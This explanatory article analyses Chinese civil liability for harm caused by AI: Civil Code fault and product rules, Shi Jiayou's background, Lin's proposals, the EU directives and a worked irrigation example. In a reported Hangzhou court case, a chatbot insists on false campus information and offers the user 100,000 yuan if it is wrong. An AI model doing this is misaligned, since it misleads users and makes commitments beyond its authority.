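# Shi Jiayou on civil liability for harm caused by AI

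## Who is Shi Jiayou, and how does Chinese law deal with harm caused by AI?

Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm, separate from criminal punishment and regulatory fines. When an AI system causes harm, the developer who built it, the provider who offers it to others, or the user who put it to work could be liable. China has no statute that settles which of them pays, so its courts and scholars start from general civil law, chiefly the Civil Code, and debate how far the existing rules apply. Shi Jiayou (石佳友) is a scholar of Chinese civil law.

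Shi is a professor at Renmin University of China Law School. An author note at the Dutch bookseller Donner also lists him as executive director of the Research Centre for Civil and Commercial Law and director of the Francophone Legal Research Centre. He earned doctorates from Paris I in 2005 and Renmin in 2006, and his *Curriculum Vitae* lists his fields as comparative law, international commercial law and EU law. According to the University of Geneva's profile, *Professor SHI Jiayou*, he wrote a 2006 book in French on the codification of Chinese civil law in light of the French experience. He also sat on the expert committees that the China Law Society set up in 2016 to draft the Civil Code's new sections on contract and on personality rights, such as reputation, likeness and privacy. The Geneva profile was written before he became a full professor and lists no work on AI liability.

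### The rules in the Civil Code

Harm between people who need have no contract with each other is the subject of tort law, which fills the seventh book of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020), in force since 1 January 2021. The default there is fault liability: the defendant pays only if the victim proves that the defendant acted intentionally or carelessly. Under the first paragraph of Article 1165, a person who through fault infringes another's civil rights and causes damage must answer for it. (One common English version drops the words "causes damage". The Chinese text, which prevails, has them, and so does Wang Zhu's *English Translation of Book of Tort Liability of Civil Code of China* (2021).)

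Lin (2025) gives the usual definition of negligence in *L'I.A et la responsabilité civile*, the Chinese national report for a conference of the Association Henri Capitant, a society of lawyers whose Chinese section Shi has chaired. A person is negligent if they should have foreseen the damage but did not, or if they foresaw it but wrongly trusted that it would not happen. An AI system cannot be at fault, so the victim has to find a person or company that was.

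The second paragraph of Article 1165 covers presumed fault, which reverses the burden of proof by assuming the defendant was at fault unless the defendant proves otherwise. A court may presume fault only where a law provides for it, as one does for personal information. Zhu (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, an article on AI that generates false personal information, therefore applies presumed fault to those who handle personal information and ordinary fault to everyone else.

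Article 1166 also requires a law to provide for strict liability, under which the defendant pays without fault (Chinese texts call it no-fault liability). A judge cannot hold AI developers strictly liable just because the judge thinks AI is dangerous. Zhao reports in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the guidance the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September 2026 keeps ordinary fault as the default for AI disputes. A victim who wants to avoid proving fault must therefore show that the AI system falls under an existing category of strict liability.

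Product liability is the obvious basis for claims over harm caused by AI. Under Article 1202, the producer of a defective product must compensate the people whom the defect harms, even if the producer was careful. Under Article 1203, the victim may sue either the producer or the seller without first working out who was to blame. A seller who pays can then recover the money from the producer if the producer caused the defect, and a producer who pays can recover it from the seller if the seller's fault caused the defect. Article 1204 extends this right of recovery to claims against carriers and warehouse keepers.

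The remaining product articles concern ongoing dangers. Anyone endangered by a defect can demand that the producer or seller remove the danger (Article 1205). Producers and sellers who discover a defect after sale must stop selling, warn customers or recall the product, and if they are slow or do too little, they are liable for the extra damage (Article 1206). Article 1207 allows punitive damages against those who knew of a defect and kept producing or selling, or who failed to take effective remedial measures, but only where someone died or suffered serious injury to health.

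The other candidate is Article 1236, which makes anyone who carries on a highly dangerous activity liable for the harm it causes, even without fault. The articles that follow it cover nuclear facilities, aircraft, explosives, high-voltage electricity and high-speed rail, among other things. Lin puts autonomous vehicles, medical AI and surgical robots in this category. Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, objects that calling an activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability. Lin's own worked answers support Wu, perhaps unintentionally, because neither uses Article 1236. For a self-driving car that swerves into oncoming traffic, Lin relies on product liability and the driver's duty of care. For a diagnostic system that misses a cancer, Lin relies on the hospital's fault and, if the system counts as a medical device, on product liability.

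Articles 1194 to 1197 set separate rules for online service providers. Providers, like their users, are liable for their own infringements. A victim of a user's post can send the provider a notice with preliminary evidence and the victim's real identity. The provider must forward the notice to the user and take necessary measures, such as deleting the post. If it does not act in time, it is jointly liable with the user for any additional harm that results. The user can send the provider a declaration denying the infringement, and the provider must then lift the measures unless the complainant sues or complains to the authorities within a reasonable period. A provider that knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing is jointly liable even without a notice.

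These rules work well enough for a deepfake video, because the victim can ask both the publisher and the platform to take it down. They work less well for a chatbot's own false statements, because the notice procedure is designed for cases with a victim, a user who posts and a provider that hosts. When the provider's model wrote the text, there may be no user who posted it.

### Is software a product?

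The Civil Code does not define "product", so lawyers use Article 2 of the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国产品质量法* (2018), the Product Quality Law, which circularly defines a product as a product that has been processed or manufactured and is for sale. The definition excludes construction projects, but not the building materials used in them.

A robot vacuum cleaner, including its software, is clearly a product, but it is much less clear whether a program that customers use through a website is one. The customer receives no physical object and may pay nothing, so it looks like a service. The Hangzhou Internet Court has refused to apply product liability to a generative AI service, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). The article *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, on reforming AI product liability, takes a broader view. It argues that a product need not be tangible, that even the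 information an AI system produces may be one, and that lawyers have to separate products from services type by type.

Legislation is unlikely to settle this soon. *关于征求《中华人民共和国产品质量法（公开征求意见稿）》意见的通知* (2023), a notice from China's market regulator, SAMR, invited comments on a revision of the Product Quality Law until 18 November 2023. The new Article 2 in the draft, *中华人民共和国产品质量法（公开征求意见稿）* (2023), defines a product as a processed "article" (物品) for sale. This removes the circularity, but if anything the new wording favours physical things more. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), does not include the revision. It lists AI only among the subjects on which officials should press ahead with research and drafting, and gives no date for a bill.

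Even if an AI system counts as a product, the victim must still show that it was defective. In general terms, a defect is a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect. Article 46 of China's Product Quality Law defines it as an unreasonable danger to people or to others' property. Where national or industry safety standards exist, a defect means failure to meet them. Read literally, this rule means that a dangerous product is not defective if it meets those standards.

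The harder cases for AI are those with no standard. A system that classifies images or sensor readings will get some of them wrong, and buyers know this, so one wrong output does not prove a defect. The victim has to argue that the system erred too often, or that its designers left out a safeguard that would have made the errors harmless. Lin would count opaque decisions, biased data and unpredictable learning among the possible sources of a defect. This list is broad, but each item would still have to amount to an unreasonable danger under Article 46.

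The producer also has defences under Article 41 of the same law. It is not liable if it proves that it never put the product into circulation, that the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation, or that the science and technology of that time could not have revealed the defect (the development-risk defence). The second and third defences depend on the date of circulation, which is easy to establish for a kettle. But software changes after sale, through updates and sometimes through further learning, so a defect may first appear two years after delivery.

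Lin argues that an update that significantly changes a system's functions or risks may count as a new product, while a routine fix continues the old one but leaves the producer responsible for its effects. This is sensible, though it is Lin's reading and not the wording of the statute. For the development-risk defence, Lin would measure scientific knowledge by the industry's agreed technical standards. Producers would probably welcome that, since industry consensus can lag behind published research. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* would instead restrict the defence by distinguishing AI systems according to risk and requiring producers to keep monitoring their systems after sale.

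### Why the proof is difficult

Opacity is the best-known problem. A large trained model has no line of code that a victim's expert can identify as the mistake. Its behaviour comes from numerical settings produced by training, which the developer holds along with the test results and operating logs. This makes both routes to compensation difficult, because a victim who alleges fault must show what the developer failed to do, and one who alleges a defect must show what is wrong with the design. Ning and Li (2020), in *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, argue that design defects in AI are so hard to prove that the burden of proof on them should shift to the defendant.

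Autonomy causes a different difficulty, which would remain even if the developer published everything. Negligence depends on what someone should have foreseen. If a system acts in a way that nobody programmed or expected, the developer can argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen it. Lin accepts that logs and training data showing unpredictability may reduce liability. Oddly, this gives developers of less predictable systems a better excuse. A victim can reply that the developer should have foreseen this general kind of error and guarded against it. The outcome then depends largely on how broadly the court defines the error that the developer should have foreseen.

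Having many parties involved also makes a claim harder. The questionnaire that Lin answered lists developers, manufacturers, operators, users, data suppliers and owners, and each can blame the others. Under Chinese law, if several wrongdoers acted together, or if each one's act alone would have caused all the harm, the victim can claim the full sum from any of them. If their separate acts caused the harm only in combination, each pays only a share, and the shares are equal if the court cannot determine them. But to use these rules, the victim usually has to know roughly who did what.

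Lin also writes that in high-risk cases the developer is presumed at fault and must disprove causation. This is better read as a view of how courts might adapt the rules than as settled law, though it would help victims greatly if it were settled. Article 1165 allows a presumption of fault only where the law provides for one, and Lin says elsewhere in the same report that China has no clear law on liability for AI damage.

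### A flooded house

Suppose a farmer buys an AI-controlled irrigation system from a dealer. The developer designed the system, trained its software and markets the whole kit, including the pumps and valves, under its own name. One night the software misreads a soil-moisture sensor, treats wet ground as dry and leaves the water running. The water floods the house next door, and the neighbour loses 100,000 yuan.

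The neighbour could start by claiming fault. To hold the farmer liable, the neighbour must prove a careless act or omission that led to the flood, such as ignoring an alarm or never cleaning the sensor although the manual required it. A farmer who did everything the manual asked will probably owe nothing. The neighbour might prove that the dealer installed the system carelessly. To hold the developer liable, the neighbour would have to show, for example, that its engineers never tested the software with faulty sensor readings, but the developer holds the test records.

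If the neighbour proves that both the developer and the farmer were careless, and that neither's carelessness alone would have flooded the house, the court divides the 100,000 yuan loss between them. If it holds the developer 70 per cent responsible and the farmer 30 per cent, the developer owes 70,000 yuan and the farmer 30,000. If the court cannot determine the shares, each owes 50,000. If the developer is bankrupt, the neighbour cannot collect the developer's share from the farmer.

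Product liability looks better for the neighbour, who can claim the full 100,000 yuan from either the developer, as producer, or the dealer, as seller, even without having bought anything from them. The farmer neither made nor sold the system, so is not liable on this basis. The neighbour must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If the dealer pays and the developer caused the defect, the dealer can recover the money from the developer. Lin reaches much the same result for a system that misreads soil sensors and floods a farm's own fields, holding the producer or seller liable for design defects such as errors in the algorithm's logic. In that case the farmer may also have a contract claim against the provider, which a neighbour lacks.

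An expert may even be able to prove the defect without examining the software. If the system had no upper limit on how long the valves could stay open, the expert can establish that and argue that the omission made the system unreasonably dangerous. The development-risk defence looks weak, since engineers have long known that sensors fail. The developer would do better to argue that the defect was not there when the system went on sale, for instance because the farmer later fitted an unsuitable sensor. If the developer's own update introduced the error, the outcome depends on whether the court accepts something like Lin's view of updates.

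Article 1236, which covers highly dangerous activities, does not apply here because watering a field is not comparable to running a nuclear plant. Articles 1194 to 1197, which cover harm caused online, do not apply because nobody posted anything online.

Suppose instead that the farmer bought pumps, valves and sensors from a hardware company and subscribed to control software that another company runs on its own servers. The sensor sent a correct signal, the software misread it, and the valves opened and closed as instructed. The hardware has no obvious defect, and the software company can argue that it supplied a service rather than a product. Ning and Li would deal with such gaps by adding AI designers to those strictly liable for defective products, which would take new legislation. Until then, the neighbour may have to sue the software company for fault, and the evidence would be on that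 company's servers.

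## What liability rules does Shi propose for AI?

An incomplete search found no accessible text by Shi on AI liability, so it is unclear what rules he proposes, or whether he wants new legislation or a new reading of the Code. Lin offers one set of answers under the same Code, but these are Lin's own views, and Shi's past chairmanship of the association's Chinese section is not evidence that he shares them.

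### Fault or strict liability

Lin classifies AI systems by function and by risk. Under the first classification, generative AI, which produces content from a user's input, may fall under the rules on contracts for work, in which one party undertakes to produce a result for another. Systems that analyse data fall under ordinary fault liability. The second classification uses risk tiers similar to those in the EU's AI Act. Chatbots are low-risk and stay under fault liability, though platforms must control the content. Self-driving cars and medical AI are high-risk and subject to strict liability. Anyone who uses a prohibited tool, such as deepfake software used for illegal purposes, is presumed to be at fault.

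These two schemes conflict. A program that looks for cancer in a scan analyses data, which points to fault liability, but it is also medical AI, which points to strict liability. Lin does not say which should prevail. The risk tiers also lack the statutory basis that presumed fault and strict liability need. Lin reports that Chinese courts refer to the tiers but that China has not put them into its own law.

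Lin reports that the literature is divided on whether strict liability would be a good idea. Supporters argue that it is fairer because AI decisions are opaque and victims struggle to prove the developer's fault. Opponents fear that compliance costs would drive small and medium-sized companies out of the market. They add that nobody agrees on how to divide liability among developers, users and service providers.

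The supporters' argument doesn't fully justify strict liability. If the problem is proof, the legislature could make developers prove that they were careful and exempt those who succeed. To justify holding careful developers liable as well, supporters need a further reason, such as the principle that whoever profits from a risk should bear its costs. The opponents' concern about small companies is valid, but fault liability leaves more of the loss with victims, who may be even less able to bear it. Opponents also point to the lack of agreement on who should pay, but the Code already settles this for defective products by letting the victim sue either the producer or the seller. The objection is more serious for online services, for which the Code names no equivalent pair.

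In the short term, Lin expects China to keep extending existing law to AI and adding rules for particular sectors. A draft AI law appeared in the State Council's legislative plans for both 2023 and 2024, but no statute resulted. In the longer term, Lin thinks China could introduce algorithm registration, traceable data, ethical review and duties that vary with risk. It could also extend strict liability to the unpredictable behaviour of autonomous systems, taking account of what the developer could technically foresee.

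That qualification could undo much of the extension. If a developer escapes liability whenever it could not have foreseen the behaviour, the rule is close to negligence and fails in the cases it was meant for. If foreseeability affects only the amount of compensation, the victim at least recovers something. Lin does not settle which of these effects foreseeability should have.

### Products and safety standards

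Lin treats a defect in an AI system's hardware or software as grounds for strict product liability, and gives the failure of an autonomous driving system as an example. That example does not settle whether a program offered only online is a product.

The suggestion that generative platforms have a contract for work with their users points towards treating what they provide as a service. This may help a paying customer who receives bad output, but not a stranger whom a chatbot falsely describes as a criminal. The stranger has no contract with the provider and has to rely on tort law.

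Lin writes that if an AI system strictly follows industry standards and best practice but still causes harm, the law will generally consider the duty of care met and treat the harm as an unavoidable accident. A clear breach of the standards shows fault. A company that complied in the past may still become liable later if it stops updating its security measures.

This is more generous to developers than it may seem. Read literally, Article 46 of the Product Quality Law already rules out a defect when a product complies with the standard, so a victim of a compliant system may be unable to prove either a defect or fault. The victim would then have to argue that the standard did not cover the danger, or that the developer failed to keep up with it. Where an industry has written its own lax standard, courts would do better to treat compliance only as evidence of care.

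### Who has to prove what

Lin describes a test called adequate causation, under which an act counts as the cause of a harm only if a reasonable probability links the two. In contract cases, the breach must have caused the loss directly, and the loss must have been reasonably foreseeable. Tort law is more flexible. A court may ask whether the harm would have happened without the act, or whether the act very probably caused it.

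An opaque system makes even the flexible version hard to satisfy, so Lin suggests several ways to help the victim:

- If the system had a known defect, such as a missing safety certification, the court presumes causation, and nobody has to explain the algorithm's reasoning in full.
- The developer must hand over its logs and training data so that experts can trace the decision.
- A victim who proves that they took reasonable precautions no longer has to prove fault, and the defendant must disprove it.
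- Where several AI systems, or AI systems and people, interact, the victim may ask each party to prove that it was not at fault.

Combined with Lin's reversal of the burden of proof in high-risk cases, these rules would leave little of ordinary fault liability. Most victims of a black-box system can show that they were reasonably careful, and the burden would then shift to the defendant. That may be good policy, but it would need legislation and is hard to reconcile with Lin's own statement that most AI cases require proof of fault.

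The presumption based on certification has a different weakness. A missing certificate shows that nobody checked the system, which is some evidence of carelessness but not much evidence of causation. Suppose a hospital uses an uncertified program to read scans and a patient's cancer gets worse. The program may have missed the tumour, or it may have found the tumour and the treatment failed. A court could sensibly start from a presumption here, but only if the hospital and the developer can rebut it with the scan and the program's output. Lin does not say what evidence would be enough to rebut it.

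The duty to hand over records looks like the most useful of these ideas, and it would require less change to the law. The victim gets the material needed to make a case but doesn't win automatically. Operating logs would often help more than training data. In the flooded house case, a record of the sensor readings and valve commands would probably show what went wrong, whereas an expert might need months to examine the training data.

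### Dividing liability among developers, providers and users

Lin gives each party its own duty of care. Developers must protect data and make their algorithms safe and lawful. Manufacturers must supply products without defects, with clear instructions and warnings. Operators, who deploy and run the systems, must monitor them and respond quickly to reports of infringement. Those who run generative AI must also filter out illegal content. Users must use the system lawfully and not give it illegal instructions or data.

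The users' duty is oddly narrow, covering people who misuse AI but not those who trust it too much, such as an accountant who files whatever figures a program produces. General negligence law would still apply to the accountant, so the gap may be an oversight in the list rather than a deliberate exemption.

When an autonomous system does something its makers never planned, Lin holds whoever controls it responsible, such as the operator, or applies product liability. Lin bases this on a duty to anticipate what the technology may do. If several AI systems interact to cause harm, their manufacturers share liability according to fault. If a user improperly interferes with a system's decisions, each party's share depends on how much it contributed to the result.

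Lin would have experts quantify the AI system's contribution, and suggests that a developer could bear most of the liability where a biased algorithm leads to discrimination. Experts can help to show that the bias affected a decision, but if an employer ignored complaints about the software for a year, no technical test can determine whether the employer's share of the liability should be 20 or 40 per cent. The judge has to decide that by comparing how badly the developer and the employer behaved.

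Xu (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, would not hold generative AI providers liable for harm that occurs after someone has put the infringing output to further use.

The victim's own conduct can also reduce the compensation. Lin would judge victims who know little about AI by the standard of a reasonable user, not a specialist. Someone who deliberately exploits a flaw in the system may recover nothing, and someone who changes its settings without permission may lose some or all of the claim. Under strict liability, ordinary carelessness would only reduce the award. Lin's example is a passenger not wearing a seat belt in a self-driving car.

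Even that reduction is open to question if liability is based on a highly dangerous activity. For high-speed rail and high-voltage electricity, Article 1240 of the Code allows a reduction when the victim was grossly negligent, and does not mention ordinary carelessness. If courts treated self-driving cars the same way, the passenger could argue that forgetting a seat belt was not gross negligence. Product liability has no such rule, so the choice between the two could change how much the passenger receives, even though both are forms of strict liability.

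Lin also expects people to protect themselves by not giving AI platforms sensitive biometric data, such as voiceprints and facial data, that others could use to make deepfakes. This is reasonable advice, but it would be a poor reason to reduce compensation. Many people appear in photographs and recordings that others have posted online, and a deepfake maker can use those even if the victim has never used an AI platform.

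## How do the EU's liability reforms compare?

Several of Lin's ideas about evidence and the burden of proof would need legislation in China. The EU has already tried to legislate on the same problems. In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed two directives, which member states must implement through their own legislation. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers defective products, is now law, but the AI Liability Directive, which dealt with fault, never became law.

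EU law is one of Shi's fields, but the search found nothing by him on either directive, so this section can only compare the two legal systems.

### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have kept each country's definition of fault and helped victims prove their claims. It would have covered any kind of damage and any victim, including companies.

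Under Article 3, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to hand over relevant evidence about the system. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, defines which systems are high-risk and makes companies keep records on them, but it gives victims no right to see those records. A victim could apply for an order before suing, but only if the company had already refused to provide the evidence and the victim had enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and to protect trade secrets.

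If a defendant disobeyed the order to disclose evidence, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. For example, if a developer withheld its records on training data, the court would presume that the data fell short of the AI Act's standards, though the developer could try to rebut this. Refusing a victim's request before any court order would not trigger the presumption, so companies would have little reason to cooperate early.

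Proving a breach doesn't get a victim far if nobody can tell whether it affected the AI system's behaviour. Article 4 therefore created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had led to the system's output, or to its failure to produce one. It had three conditions:

- The victim had proved, or the court had presumed, that the defendant breached a duty directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred.
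- It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output.
- The victim had proved that the output caused the damage.

Suppose the farmer in the irrigation case never cleaned the soil sensor, although the manual required it to prevent flooding. If the court considered this a breach of such a duty, it could presume that the dirt led the software to leave the water running. The neighbour would still have to prove that this water flooded the house. If the farmer had only failed to register the system with an authority, the presumption would not apply, because that failure is unlikely to have affected what the software did.

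The rules also varied with the system and the defendant. Against the provider of a high-risk system, the presumption could rest only on breaches of certain AI Act requirements, such as those on training data, human oversight and accuracy. The provider could avoid it by showing that the victim had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove causation. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. An irrigation controller on a private farm would probably not be high-risk, so the neighbour would have had to meet that test and could not have used Article 3 to get the logs.

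The proposal excluded harm caused by a person who acted on an AI system's advice. The Commission reasoned that if a doctor acted on a program's wrong diagnosis, tracing the harm to a human act would be no harder than in a case without AI. That is true of the doctor's decision, but the program's mistake would be harder to trace, and the proposal would not have helped a patient who wanted to sue the developer.

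Unlike Lin, the Commission rejected reversing the burden of proof, because doing so might expose companies to more liability and slow the uptake of AI. Most business respondents to its consultation thought strict liability disproportionate, and the Commission put off deciding on it until a review five years after the deadline for national laws.

That review will not happen because the Commission has withdrawn the proposed AI Liability Directive. It announced the withdrawal in the work programme it adopted on 11 February 2025, giving "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published the formal notice on 6 October 2025, as the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) records.

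The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's approach to AI regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but says the proposal's prospects were poor before the summit. Within the EU, the European Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's history of it, *AI liability directive*.

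Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). This argument is awkward because the Commission had proposed the directive to prevent fragmentation. It has some basis, since the proposal set only a minimum and member states could have given victims more protection. But without the directive, the 27 national systems remain, with no common minimum for AI claims.

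### The revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for national laws. It is unclear how many of the 27 member states have passed theirs. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after the December 2026 deadline, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so people harmed by older products will still have to rely on the 1985 rules.

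In China, it is unclear whether online software is a product. The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or customers use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the contents of an e-book. Chatbots are a difficult case because the program is a product, but a wrong answer about a drug dose is much like a wrong sentence in a book. A victim could argue that the program is defective because it gives dangerous answers, but it is unclear from the directive's text whether that argument would succeed.

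Under the EU reforms, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court also considers foreseeable misuse, other products likely to be connected to it, and whether it can keep learning after sale. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Compliance with safety rules is one factor among several, whereas in China it may rule out a defect.

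The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Lin, by contrast, would let evidence of unpredictability reduce the developer's liability. The EU approach is better on this point, because the developer chose to sell a system that could behave unpredictably and the victim had no say in that choice.

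#### Updates and defences

As in China, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. But it cannot use this defence for defects due to software, updates or connected digital services within its control, or to the absence of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still send updates remains in control. The directive does not require it to provide them, but it may have to pay for the harm if it doesn't. If the owner fails to install a safety update, the manufacturer may escape liability for the resulting defect.

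A modification, whether from an update or from the system's own learning, can turn a product into a new one if it changes the original purpose or performance in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also increases or changes the danger. This rule resembles Lin's view of major updates, but member states have to write it into law.

The EU keeps the development-risk defence, but in a stricter form than Lin's. Courts must look at the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not just at industry standards. They must also consider what became known while the manufacturer still controlled the product. A developer that keeps updating its software therefore seems to lose the defence once researchers discover the defect. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and may pass new ones for specific types of product if they can show a public interest.

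Another defence applies only when a legal requirement itself caused the defect. A company could not use it merely because it had met every standard.

#### Evidence and presumptions

The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Once the victim presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can require the defendant to present this evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which matters when it consists of several million lines of logs. This disclosure rule covers all products, unlike the one in the AI Liability Directive, which covers only high-risk AI.

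A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The directive's example of a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A missing log counts as a breach of a safety rule if the law required the product to keep one. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes.

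A more general presumption applies to complex cases. If the victim still faces excessive difficulty proving the case after disclosure, but shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect. The same rule applies to causation. The victim does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even why its workings make the claim hard to prove. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

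This is more cautious than the full reversal of the burden of proof that Ning and Li propose for design defects. The victim has to provide some evidence first, and how much depends on how national courts interpret "likely" and "excessive". De Boiscuille, in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, thinks the reform only partly addresses victims' problems with evidence, and describes it as an updated version of the old regime. That seems fair, although the update is large for a victim who has no access to the developer's records.

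#### Whose losses the directive covers

Only natural persons can claim in their own right. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work, and the loss of data that nobody uses professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own.

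This limits the practical importance of calling software a product. In the Hangzhou Internet Court's case on generative AI, Chambers reports, the user had received inaccurate information about applying to a college. If the only loss was financial, a similar user in the EU could not recover it under the directive. A person whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal could not recover under it either, unless they suffer a recognised psychological injury as a result. Such victims have to use other national or EU rules, and the AI Liability Directive would have helped with many of their claims.

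The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply without any commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a commercial product, the company, rather than the volunteers who wrote it, is liable for the software's defects. Software supplied in exchange for personal data is generally commercial, even if its code is open. Wu proposes a similar exemption in China for non-commercial, fully open-source AI, but accepts that open release may increase misuse.

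### The flooded house under EU law

The neighbour's home would qualify as private property. If the irrigation kit came from a single developer, the neighbour could claim the full loss from that developer, even if the farmer's carelessness had contributed to the flood. Claiming from the dealer would be harder than in China. In the EU, a dealer is normally liable only if no manufacturer, importer or similar business in the EU can be found, and the dealer fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

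The neighbour could request the operating logs, and if the developer withheld them, the court would presume a defect. Even without the logs, watering wet ground all night may count as an obvious malfunction. Flooding is typical of valves that fail to close, so the court would probably presume causation too.

The developer could not argue that the defect arose after sale if its own update had introduced the error. It could still make that argument if the farmer had fitted an unsuitable sensor, though the neighbour would reply that a safe controller should cope with the sensors customers are likely to connect to it.

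The directive would make the most difference where the farmer bought hardware from one company and subscribed to control software from another. The software company could not avoid strict liability for defective software by arguing that it supplied a service. The hardware company would share that liability if it had integrated the software into its system or consented to the connection. Making pumps that other companies' software can control would not by itself count as consent.

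The farmer would do worse under the directive than under Chinese law as Lin reads it. If the water ruined the farm's own crops, the directive would provide no compensation, because the farmer grows them exclusively for business. The farmer would have to claim in contract or under national fault law.

### Should high-risk AI carry strict liability?

Eight days after the Commission approved the withdrawal, the European Parliament published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study that its legal affairs committee had requested. The study found that neither directive deals adequately with the risks of high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. It recommends a separate strict liability regime for these systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. According to the study,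 this would avoid differences between member states.

With a single defendant, victims would not have to work out which of several companies made the mistake. The operator would need a right to recover from the others, as Chinese sellers can from producers, or it would pay for mistakes it could not have prevented. The neighbour would probably gain nothing, because the irrigation system is unlikely to be high-risk.

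Xu Rongling (2025), in *Conflicts and corrections in the attribution logic of tort liability legislation*, objects to basing liability on EU-style risk tiers. Xu argues that this confuses administrative law, which should deal with risks to the public interest, with tort law, where the liability rule should depend on which of the victim's rights is at stake. For example, the AI Act's high-risk category includes both safety components in machines and software that screens job applicants, but a physical injury and a missed job interview need not call for the same liability rule. A legislature could answer this objection by limiting strict liability to high-risk systems that can cause physical harm. Xu also concedes that the ordinary rules work poorly for AI, because the damage can be severe, information is hard to obtain and those responsible may well avoid being sued.

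Wu would keep fault liability and help victims through transparency duties and disclosure of evidence, which is close to the plan the Commission withdrew. This works when the records show what someone did wrong. If a careful developer's system injures someone and even the developer cannot explain why, disclosure will not uncover any fault. Strict liability would make the most difference in those cases.

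## How do Chinese courts and other scholars answer the same questions?

Chinese courts have begun to apply the Code's rules to chatbots, most notably in a small claim about a university campus.

### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an (2026) report in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* that on 29 June 2025 a user asked a chatbot app about applying to a university, and it gave inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It admitted the mistake after the user showed it the admissions information from the university's website, and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and ran the app.

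The court dismissed the claim. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, dates the judgment to January 2026, but late December is also possible. Neither side appealed within the 15 days allowed, and the judgment was already final when Song and Wu's report appeared on 28 January, so the court must have ruled by mid-January.

The chatbot's promise did not bind the company. The court reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise itself or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to announce its own terms, and had never said it would be bound by what the model wrote. The user also could not reasonably rely on a promise that the software had generated at random. A shop that uses a chatbot to quote prices and agree to refunds would be in a weaker position, because it uses the software to state its own terms.

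#### Why the court chose fault

The court held that the chatbot was a service and not a product, partly because China's interim rules on generative AI call it a service. Those are administrative rules, and their label does not determine who should pay for harm, but the court gave four other reasons.

The best of these reasons is that a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard, so a court has no standard for judging whether it is defective. Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade tribunal, adds that each answer is a unique response to an open-ended request. This reasoning applies much less well to a program sold for one job, such as calculating drug doses.

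The court also noted that information is not usually highly dangerous. This is a good reason not to apply Article 1236, but product liability has never required high danger. Even a badly made chair can be defective. The court's third reason was that providers cannot adequately foresee or control what their models generate. But a bottling company is liable when a bottle explodes, even though it cannot foresee which one will. Finally, the court feared that strict liability would overburden providers and hold back the industry, which is more a policy choice than a reading of the Code.

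#### Why the claim failed

The user complained of a missed chance to apply and of the cost of checking the facts and suing. These are purely financial losses. Unlike an injury or a damaged reputation, they do not in themselves suggest that anyone acted unlawfully, so the user had to show that the company had breached a duty of care. The court described three duties:

- Providers must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits.
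- They must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give an immediate warning in specific situations where major interests are at stake.
- They must use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable.

The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents before answering. The court considered these measures reasonable care. That seems lenient on the second duty, since choosing a university arguably puts major interests at stake.

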